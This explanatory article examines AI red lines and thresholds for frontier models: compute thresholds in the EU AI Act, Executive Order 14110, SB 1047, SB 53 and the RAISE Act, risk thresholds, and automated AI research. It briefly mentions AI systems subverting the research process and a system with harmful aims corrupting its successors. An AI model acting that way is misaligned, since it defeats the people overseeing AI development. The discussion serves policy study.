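# Regulatory red lines for advanced AI: arguments for and against fixed capability thresholds

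## What a red line is and how a capability threshold works

A red line for artificial intelligence is a limit, fixed in advance, on what an AI system may be or do. If a developer crosses it, a prohibition or another major response follows, such as the company halting training or a government blocking the model's release. Red lines are part of the regulation of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A small number of companies build these models by using enormous amounts of computation to process text and other data, and nobody can fully predict what a new model will be able to do before it exists. Lawmakers, companies and treaty drafters have therefore tried to specify in advance the point at which a developer should no longer be free to proceed as it chooses.

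The term "red line" has an older history in arms control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) connects it with the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat certain risks as intolerable and forbid them outright. In AI, the strength of the response varies more. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) counts red lines among the most aggressive proposals for reducing AI risk, because crossing one is supposed to trigger a large response. Many existing thresholds only require a company to run tests or file a report. The most discussed kind is the capability threshold, a stated level of what an AI system can do at which specified duties or prohibitions begin, and whether it amounts to a red line depends on what happens when a model reaches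 it.

Every such limit has a trigger, a measurement, a body that decides, and a consequence. For example, a rule might bar companies from releasing any model that can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. The trigger is that ability. The measurement might be a supervised trial in which novices attempt harmless stand-in steps, some with the model's help and some without. Someone then has to judge the results, and it matters whether that is the company's own safety team, an outside laboratory or a regulator. The consequence is a ban on release, though the company could still use the model internally.

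Disputes often concern the middle two parts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed what the AI company Anthropic wrote about automated AI research in its February 2026 risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, the coarseness of its questions and the way they were framed, none of which a better-worded trigger would have fixed.

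### What a trigger can measure

The easiest trigger to apply is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can estimate it before training starts. The EU AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order set one at 10²⁶. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that such nested proxies can easily stop serving their purpose. As training methods improve, models reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models.

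A capability trigger is more directly tied to the harm. The Biden order also contained one, for models that substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it is generally impossible to measure what a model can do before it is trained, so capability is a workable basis for controlling release and a poor one for controlling development.

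Other triggers do not depend on the model's general capability. The EU AI Act bans certain uses, including systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people, and a weak model can break that ban as easily as a powerful one. California's SB 53 refers to an outcome, defining catastrophic risk through events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An outcome trigger always needs a forecast, because its purpose is to prevent the harm. A limit can also apply to the rate of progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, mentions "speed limits on capability increase per month" as one possible restriction. Such a limit needs no list of dangerous abilities, but it does need a scale that can meaningfully measure monthly changes in capability.

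The international debate centers on red lines based on capability. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the burden of proof in that debate falls mostly on developers, who would have to show that a model lacks a specified dangerous capability before it reaches the market.

### Rules, standards and two kinds of error

A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or other adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards, when applying it to what someone did. Rules typically take more work to write, because someone must settle the right answer in advance. Standards take more work to follow and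 enforce, because each person has to work out what a court will later accept, and the court then has to work it out again. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

Some of this applies only weakly to AI. A traffic rule is worth the effort of drafting because millions of drivers rely on it, whereas frontier developers are few and can afford lawyers. The better argument for a rule here is that a court may decide what was reasonable only after a catastrophe that no damages could compensate for.

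The drawback of a bright-line rule, one whose application depends on a plain fact, is that it will misclassify some cases. Suppose ten models take a test of dangerous knowledge, scored out of 100. Six are harmless and score 22, 31, 38, 45, 57 and 68. Four are dangerous and score 52, 63, 74 and 88. The test is informative but noisy, as real tests are, and the regulator sees only the scores.

| Rule blocks models scoring at least | Models blocked | Harmless models blocked | Dangerous models released |
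|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 60 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A cut-off can err by blocking a harmless model (over-inclusion) or by letting a dangerous one through (under-inclusion). Every cut-off on this scale makes at least two mistakes, so choosing the number means choosing which kind of mistake to prefer. A regulator who thinks a dangerous release is far worse than a lost product should pick 50 and accept that two harmless models will be blocked. A panel applying a standard such as "unreasonable risk" could examine the harmless model that scored 68 and perhaps find that it had memorised textbooks but offered no practical help. The same panel could also persuade itself to clear the dangerous model that scored 52.

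Kaplow distinguishes how simple a law is from when its content is decided, so a rule set in advance can still be elaborate. The regulator in the example could decide in advance to require a second test for every model scoring between 50 and 70, which would probably reduce errors but cost more.

Besides being noisy, a score becomes a worse guide to the danger once it decides whether a product may go on sale, because developers then have a reason to train for it (economists know this as Goodhart's law). Fixed thresholds also become outdated. In the 1990s the United States used a threshold of theoretical operations per second to control supercomputer exports. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed it, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete, and for several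 years the controls were ineffective at best. An American agency usually needs several months to several years to amend a regulation of this sort.

### From tolerable harm to a capability threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes starting from the harm when deciding where a line should go. It defines a risk threshold by how likely and how severe a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable, whereas a capability threshold describes only what a model can do. Older industries use risk thresholds routinely. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

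Getting from a red line to a capability threshold takes three steps. Someone decides how much risk is tolerable, models how an AI's abilities could lead to the harm, and then looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that society will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly increase in the chance of a biological attack that kills a thousand people, and that 20 groups a year would attempt one. An AI model could then be allowed to raise each group's chance of success by about 5 in a million, since 20 × 0.000005 = 0.0001. The capability threshold is the test result that corresponds to that much help. If there are actually 200 groups, the permissible help shrinks tenfold, although nothing about the AI has changed. A threshold expressed only as a test score doesn't show that it depends on the estimated number of groups.

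Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in stating the risk anyway. It ties a company's conduct to harms the public cares about, and puts cyberattacks and biological weapons on a common scale, so that safety money goes where it does the most good. It connects risk estimates to decisions in which companies might otherwise ignore them. It leaves developers free to find new safety measures, whereas a detailed rule might lock in premature ones. Finally, a company that has committed to a limit in advance can less easily decide that the risk is acceptable once its product is finished.

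The same commitment gives the company a motive to produce a low risk estimate, and the estimates are uncertain enough to allow it. This is the main objection, and Koessler and colleagues concede it. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare events that nobody has experienced. General-purpose models also have countless effects, and a developer cannot foresee all of them or fairly be held responsible for all of them. Standards for tolerable risk vary widely across industries and countries, with the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranging from one in a million to one in a hundred billion. The baseline is also open to dispute. If each company may count its competitors' models as part of the existing risk, each can argue that its own adds little, and all of them can act recklessly at once.

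They advise that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds without determining them, and that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. That seems right, but it leaves the red lines dependent on judgement. Two years later, Jackson and colleagues found that the thresholds in use were still largely qualitative, and that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" were too loose to enforce consistently. They add that test scores indicate that a capability exists but don't measure the probability or size of the harm.

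### Why automated AI research gets a line of its own

Most proposed capability thresholds concern a recognisable weapon or crime. Automated AI R&D is a more unusual candidate, in which AI systems do the research and engineering needed to build new AI systems, with little or no human work. A system that is good at this could help build a better one, which could in turn help build one better still. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that it would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

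Ord worries about the loop's indirect effects, since the loop itself harms nobody directly. It would probably speed up the creation of dangerous capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A lead of a few months over a rival could become decisive, and a single system with harmful aims could corrupt all its successors.

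*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that legal requirements that begin at public deployment do not apply when a company automates its research without releasing anything.

It is unclear where the line would go because the terms cover such different things. Ord applies "recursive self-improvement" even to cases in which humans still do almost all the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates two conditions that people often confuse, either of which can hold without the other. AI R&D is automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining once AI is enough to speed up progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

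The main doubt about this worry is that something other than research talent will run short. Testing new ideas takes computing power, some improvements in method help only in larger training runs, and progress may depend on fresh data. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that chip-making is a physical process that nobody can speed up at will. The evidence on computing power is mixed. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes an analysis by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu of data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In one version of their model, extra research labour can replace computing power, so software alone could drive an acceleration. When they account for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour and computing power are complements, and computing power remains a bottleneck.

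Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate whether acceleration in AI research would sustain itself by multiplying three quantities: how strongly research effort raises the efficiency of AI methods, how strongly that efficiency raises capability, and how strongly capability feeds back into research effort. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. They set the first quantity at about 1 and the second at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The third must then exceed about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and engineers there reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point, so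 Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough. They think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think that the gain per point is rising and that self-sustaining acceleration is possible in the near future.

The inputs to that sum are much less certain than its form. Anthropic also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cautions that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output there, though some METR colleagues dispute this. A regulator who set the line at, say, a threefold speed-up would currently reach a different conclusion from each measure.

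## What 25 AI researchers said about a red line for automated AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered, in order, what the researcher expected automated AI research to look like, what companies would do with it, and risks, remedies and red lines.

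Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed, and about one in seven agreed. They found seven of the 25 by searching the literature for terms such as "recursive self-improvement", and eight through workshops at two machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through professional contacts and earlier interviewees, who were asked to recommend people likely to disagree with them. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had left one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. People who agree to spend an hour discussing intelligence explosions have probably thought about them more than most, and referrals tend to stay within a social circle even when the interviewer asks for dissenters. Because the sample is small and far from random, the reasons people gave are more informative than the percentages.

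Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, with no second reader to check how the answers were sorted. For the charts of each person's position, including the one on red lines, Anthropic's AI model Claude read the anonymised transcripts one at a time and assigned a position, with "unsure" as an option.

### Broad worry and a split on red lines

According to Field and colleagues, 20 of the 25 researchers named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 transcripts, the researcher feared that it would speed up other dangers, and in 17, that institutions and human understanding would fall behind. The level of alarm is uncertain, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* counts only 14 people in the study's own chart who rated the risk as serious or primary.

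The study's figures on secrecy are also inconsistent. According to the summary, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the strongest research-capable models for internal use. In the detailed results, 20 people addressed the question clearly, of whom ten expected internal use, four expected public release and six gave mixed answers. Counting every mixed answer as internal use brings the total only to 16. The two figures may come from different ways of coding the answers, but Field and colleagues don't reconcile them.

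Nineteen transcripts contained a view on red lines clear enough to classify, and the researchers disagreed. The question was whether there were any red lines that "we should not cross", or that should set off a big response by developers or governments, and what the researcher thought of the idea. This left it very open, with no specified trigger, measurement, deciding body or consequence. One supporter may have pictured a treaty and another a government review, while an opponent may have been rejecting a benchmark score. The answers therefore can't show how many of the 25 would back any particular rule.

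Almost all of the researchers favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on a company's progress in automating its research and more outside knowledge of models that companies use only internally. Only five clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds. A person can want both, and anyone who wants a red line has an extra reason to want disclosure, since nobody can enforce a limit on a capability they cannot see. The interview guide did not ask people which they preferred. Those who stated a preference often volunteered it, like the nonprofit researcher who would "rather see mandatory reporting and monitoring than hard red lines". Field and colleagues conclude that researchers were sceptical of red lines and preferred transparency, but five people out of 25 are too few to establish this.

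Other evidence supports the narrower point that transparency is common ground. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe a closed workshop in July 2025 where researchers, officials and forecasters showed the most interest in transparency measures but did not settle on strong policy recommendations. In late 2025, a much larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. The experts assigned AI developers and governance bodies the most responsibility for dealing with those risks, but they did not rate the merits of red lines.

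All these opinions predate the advances of 2026. By August, Anthropic was reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) also cites an open statement in which 1,224 employees of frontier companies warned that their employers "could be close to automating AI research". Some people who thought a red line premature in 2025 might answer differently now.

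### What supporters see in a crude rule

A former frontier-company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed line applies regardless of circumstances, so a company under pressure to ship has little room to argue for an exception, and outsiders can tell whether it stopped. A shared line may also make it easier for rivals to hold back, because each knows that the others face the same limit.

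That trust depends on who does the measuring. If a company runs and scores its own test, people can trust the line only as much as they trust the company. A red line's wording can also leave a loophole. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of AI scientists, declared that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves unless a human explicitly approves and helps. Field and colleagues put this proposal to some of the interviewees. Under its wording, a researcher who approves a thousand AI-written changes without reading them has still given explicit approval. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that such approval is meaningless.

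### A concrete line and an abstract danger

Even supporters thought the line would be hard to specify. A forecasting researcher told Field that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk". Some interviewees, for example, saw success at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, as evidence of research ability. AI models reached gold-medal level there in 2025, when by Field and colleagues' account AI systems still could not improve themselves recursively, so a ban tied to that result would have begun too soon. Others suggested the point at which "researchers are not needed anymore", which describes the danger much better but is hard to test for and leaves almost no time to respond.

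METR's task-horizon benchmark is a more promising compromise. It measures the length of tasks AI can complete on its own, based on how long they would take a human. One researcher at a frontier company was watching for a horizon of 40 hours, perhaps five doublings away. If the horizon doubles every four months, as that researcher assumed, AI would reach 40 hours around spring 2027. A red line there would be numerical and would come with some warning. But Field points out that the trend is becoming harder to measure reliably because tasks that take people several days are difficult to assemble, so the benchmark could lose accuracy just as AI approached the line. Long programming tasks also leave out much of research. In 15 of the interviews, researchers distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

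These are objections to relying on one benchmark. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking many metrics together, including staff surveys, how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert the research process. They argue that no single metric is adequate, but that several can compensate for one another's weaknesses. For example, it would be worrying if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers were finding more defects in AI-produced work. Toner and colleagues favor mixing sources because benchmarks may give early warning but do not fully reflect real use, while evidence from inside companies reflects real use but tends to arrive late.

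If three indicators are each wrong one time in five, independently of one another, a regulator who acts only when at least two of them signal danger will be wrong about one time in ten (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104). The improvement is smaller if the errors tend to occur together, as they might if one company supplied all three readings.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* objects that Chan and colleagues' metrics would improve measurement without settling where the limit should be. It proposes a limit based on human understanding instead. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, work on it would stop, along with any release that depended on it, until they corrected the failure. Repeated failures would suspend the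 whole unit's permission to release models.

Such a line is concrete and closely tied to one part of the danger, the loss of human oversight. It does less to limit the speed of progress, because researchers could understand every change and still advance faster than society can cope with. The auditors would also have to judge how much understanding is enough. The specification problem is therefore a strong objection to a line based on a single benchmark, but a weaker one to thresholds in general. However, a rule that needs more measurements and judgement to track the danger also loses more of the simplicity that people trust.

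### Checking compliance inside a company

A researcher at a frontier AI company thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as self-improvement, since ordinary programming tools already optimise the code that AI runs on. Some interviewees thought enforcement would need authoritarian control or surveillance that nobody could justify.

Inspection would be even harder if companies kept their best research models internal. Interviewees who expected this often mentioned the advantage over competitors (12 transcripts) and the shortage of computing power (10). One suggested that $100,000 of computing might produce as much research as $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case a company could gain more by using a model itself than by selling access. But the need for revenue and investment also came up in ten transcripts as a reason to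 release models.

Secrecy is a problem for transparency rules too, because a regulator cannot tell whether a report is complete without a way to check it. Companies do have more reason to hide a capability when it would trigger a ban than when they only have to report it. Mehta (2026) warns in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that if strict controls begin at a milestone, developers may conceal their progress or race to reach it first. Toner and colleagues caution, however, that legal disclosure duties could make companies more guarded by giving their lawyers more say over what they share, and that these duties can also go out of date. Both bans and reporting rules need inspectors. Field recommends that Congress question company leaders under oath, and that the US government run its own task-horizon benchmark and fund research into verifying treaties.

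### Too early or too late

One interviewee said that a red line set too early could "handicap beneficial development", while one set too late would be useless when people needed it. A frontier-company researcher expected any near-term threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might reach it without much happening, and a ban would then have blocked useful progress for no benefit.

Stopping research too early is easier to correct than acting too late. A government that stops too early can lift the limit, although it cannot recover the lost time and may find its next warning harder to defend. If it waits until a runaway process has begun, it may be unable to correct the mistake at all. This difference matters more the more likely such a process is. The interviewees were far from certain that one would occur. Sixteen transcripts contained some scepticism about explosive growth,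 although only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

Waiting for better evidence is risky too, because a government that waits for experts to agree may act too late for a red line to help. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, experts began from such different assumptions about how AI research works that new data might not resolve their disagreement. An intelligence explosion could also be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

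### Who would adapt an adaptive rule

Some interviewees wanted rules that change with the technology. One former frontier-company researcher called fixed red lines "too rigid for a technology that's changing this fast". But in the remarks Field and colleagues quote, nobody says who would change the rules, on what evidence or how quickly. The best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), so legislatures are poorly suited to the job, and a threshold that only they can amend is fixed in practice.

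Mehta's proposal is much more detailed and is modelled on the bank-capital rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. A public coordinator would monitor how fast frontier AI was advancing over periods of weeks to a few quarters. Controls on models inside companies would tighten when progress sped up, for example through more network isolation and compulsory audits, and relax when it slowed. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to a published index but would keep the final decision. For the United States, Mehta suggests two Commerce Department bodies, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither currently has the power to demand the reports this would require.

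The index depends largely on each model's score, which is its effective training compute multiplied by its autonomy and its reach, each rated from 0 to 1. A model with 10²⁶ operations of effective compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 would score 4 × 10²⁵. If the company isolated it from outside systems and users, its reach and its score would fall almost to zero, even if it was doing most of the work on its successor. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach once a model is capable enough.

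The scheme also keeps a fixed line: if a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold announced in advance, controls can tighten at once, without waiting for the slower index. Adaptive governance can therefore include red lines, but the rest of it relies on an official's discretion. Mehta acknowledges that industry could capture the coordinator and that a government could use the office to coerce companies, and proposes cooling-off periods before officials take jobs at AI companies and expiry dates on the coordinator's powers. An official who can adjust the controls every few weeks can supervise more intelligently than a fixed red line allows, but companies also have far more to gain by lobbying that official.

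## Compute thresholds in law: the EU AI Act, the Biden order and the California bills

Legislators usually define which AI models a law covers by how much computation was used to train them, so they have mostly avoided the problem of measuring research ability. Companies can lobby over the threshold while a legislature is debating it, but once the law is in force, officials have little room to apply it more leniently to one company than to another.

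### How to count training compute

A language model is a large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns from text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each time a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the first pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

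training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission (2025) describes an "architecture-based approach" to counting compute in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. It multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that one of the Commission's reference models is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its training took 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²), or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, so the same formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 500 times as much. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction.

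The Commission's other method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the training run, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who had never seen the model could do this calculation from purchase records and data-centre logs. The inspector might be wrong about the 40%, but that would matter only for a model close to the threshold.

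*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, explains why compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers. Compute roughly tracks how well a model performs, and training a leading model requires a great deal of it. It is measurable, and a regulator can verify it after training. It is also expensive, so universities and small companies fall below a high threshold. Recital 112 of the EU AI Act relies on the fact that developers have to allocate computing power before training begins, so they can know early whether they will cross the threshold.

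Pistillo and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled. The comparison also shows the measure's weakness, since no one can work out where a car is from that distance alone.

### What happens at each threshold

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, introduced the first compute threshold for AI models. Companies had to tell the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they were protecting the model and how it had performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would finish a 10²⁶-operation run in under twelve days. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶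 operations when Biden signed the order. A company that reached it could continue after filing its report. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The European Union set a threshold ten times lower than the Biden order's and attached more obligations to it. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. (A separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.) The developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under Article 52, the developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that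 it will.

The Act combines a fixed rule with a case-by-case standard, because the presumption based on compute allows exceptions in both directions. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, but *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that the argument must rest on what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model that used less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that some smaller models may pose systemic risks because of how many people use them or what other software they are connected to. Article 51 also lets the Commission amend the threshold as methods and hardware improve, without a new act of Parliament.

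California came closest to using compute as part of a real prohibition. Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. By the time it passed, the computing also had to cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The compute threshold only determined which developers the bill covered. The prohibition depended on whether the risk was unreasonable, so a developer could have released a model trained with ten times the threshold compute if it had dealt with the risk.

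Computing gets cheaper each year, so the $100 million condition would have let developers use more of it before the bill applied. If the price halved, a developer could perform almost 2 × 10²⁶ operations without being covered. The condition protected smaller companies, but it would have raised the effective threshold just as dangerous capabilities were becoming available for less compute.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and quantity of computation rather than on a system's actual risks, as Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* recounts. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law by the same senator that kept the 10²⁶ threshold. New York's RAISE Act uses it too, and Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California and New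 York, developers of models above the threshold must publish safety information and report incidents, but they can still sell the models. These outcomes fit a wider finding in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* that, up to June 2026, the strictest state bills failed while those close to existing industry practice became law.

### The same capability for less compute

How quickly a fixed threshold loses its reach depends on how fast training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that training becomes about six times as efficient each year. If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the rate holds, then after *t* years it takes

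10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

which is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. After one year a model with this capability has fallen well below the Californian line but is still above the European one. After two it is below both. A tenfold reduction takes about 15 months, so the whole difference between the American and European thresholds is worth little more than a year of progress.

Efficiency improves less steadily than this formula implies. One good idea may bring a sudden gain followed by months without progress, and some methods save compute only in very large training runs. But a fixed threshold would still become outdated if efficiency improved more slowly. If efficiency only tripled each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years.

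This may affect frontier models as well as those that trail behind. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stated that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that outside estimates of their compute had usually been too high. These figures cast doubt on an earlier argument that companies at the frontier would use efficiency gains to make even better models, keeping their newest systems above the threshold, so that a regulator who examined those systems would see each danger when it first appeared.

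David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, had just used one of those high estimates. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks objected on 30 November that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ was about 100 times below the leading models, which would put them at 10²⁷. Kaplan was describing only one company's products, but Sacks's figure is at least ten times too high for most of that company's 2026 models, though some models may well be that large. The error also shows how little outsiders know about training compute, which is supposed to be easy to check. A regulator can verify it only if the law gives it access to the records.

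### Which of these models the laws still reach

Suppose a leading company trains a new model from scratch with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model is as capable as any on the market.

| Rule | Compute line | Position in December 2026 | The model at 5 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked | Outside |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | In force | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
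| SB 1047 | 10²⁶ and $100 million | Vetoed | Outside |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | Outside |
| RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Enacted | Outside |

Only the European rule applies to the model in this example. The American state laws would cover the company but not the model. SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and it puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Kaplan's word was "most", so Anthropic has probably trained at least one model that large. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) guessed that the company's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, are above the threshold. But SB 53 requires safety reports only on *frontier models*, which the model in the example is not. Anthropic publishes such reports on its models anyway, but a less careful company could lawfully publish nothing.

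Whether a law covers a model also depends on which computing it counts. Leading developers now follow the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and software rewards its successes. This second stage can use a great deal of compute. SB 53 counts it, along with any later fine-tuning by the developer, so a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the first stage and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and comes under the law. Counting the later stages does not push the missing Claude models over the threshold, because Anthropic's figures already include them, according to a clarification by the company's Sam McCandlish that backslashN cites.

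The EU's total also includes the computing used to generate artificial training data, which can be large when one AI model writes the material another learns from. The same model can therefore have different totals under EU and American rules. Distillation creates a related gap, because training a model to imitate a larger one can pass on much of the larger model's ability with a small part of its compute. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in 2025, addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

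Fine-tuning by someone other than the original developer is harder to deal with. In Europe, a company that modifies another's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For Llama 3.1, a third would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an enormous amount for a modification. SB 1047 set its threshold for fine-tuned versions of covered models at 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million. These thresholds sensibly exempt a hospital that adapts a model to summarise medical notes. But stripping the safeguards from a model whose files are public also takes very little compute, so no compute threshold can distinguish it from the hospital's project.

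### An incentive to use less, or a filter for closer examination

In 2024 the policy writer Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, made an early case against compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He contrasted them with American banking law, which sets stricter rules for banks above a certain size. That works tolerably because banks want to grow, whereas AI companies already want to use less compute because it is a cost, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball pointed to a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year after that model's release with about one-eighteenth as many parameters, and to the Japanese company Sakana AI, which had combined existing models into a better one with very little new training.

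Ball thought regulators would then have two bad choices. If they raised the threshold to keep pace with the frontier, it would cover only the largest companies, and smaller ones would soon reach the same capability without supervision. If they left it unchanged, cheaper computing would gradually bring much of the industry under it. Ball preferred to keep compute at most as a trigger for reporting, and otherwise to rely on existing law and on technical standards for testing.

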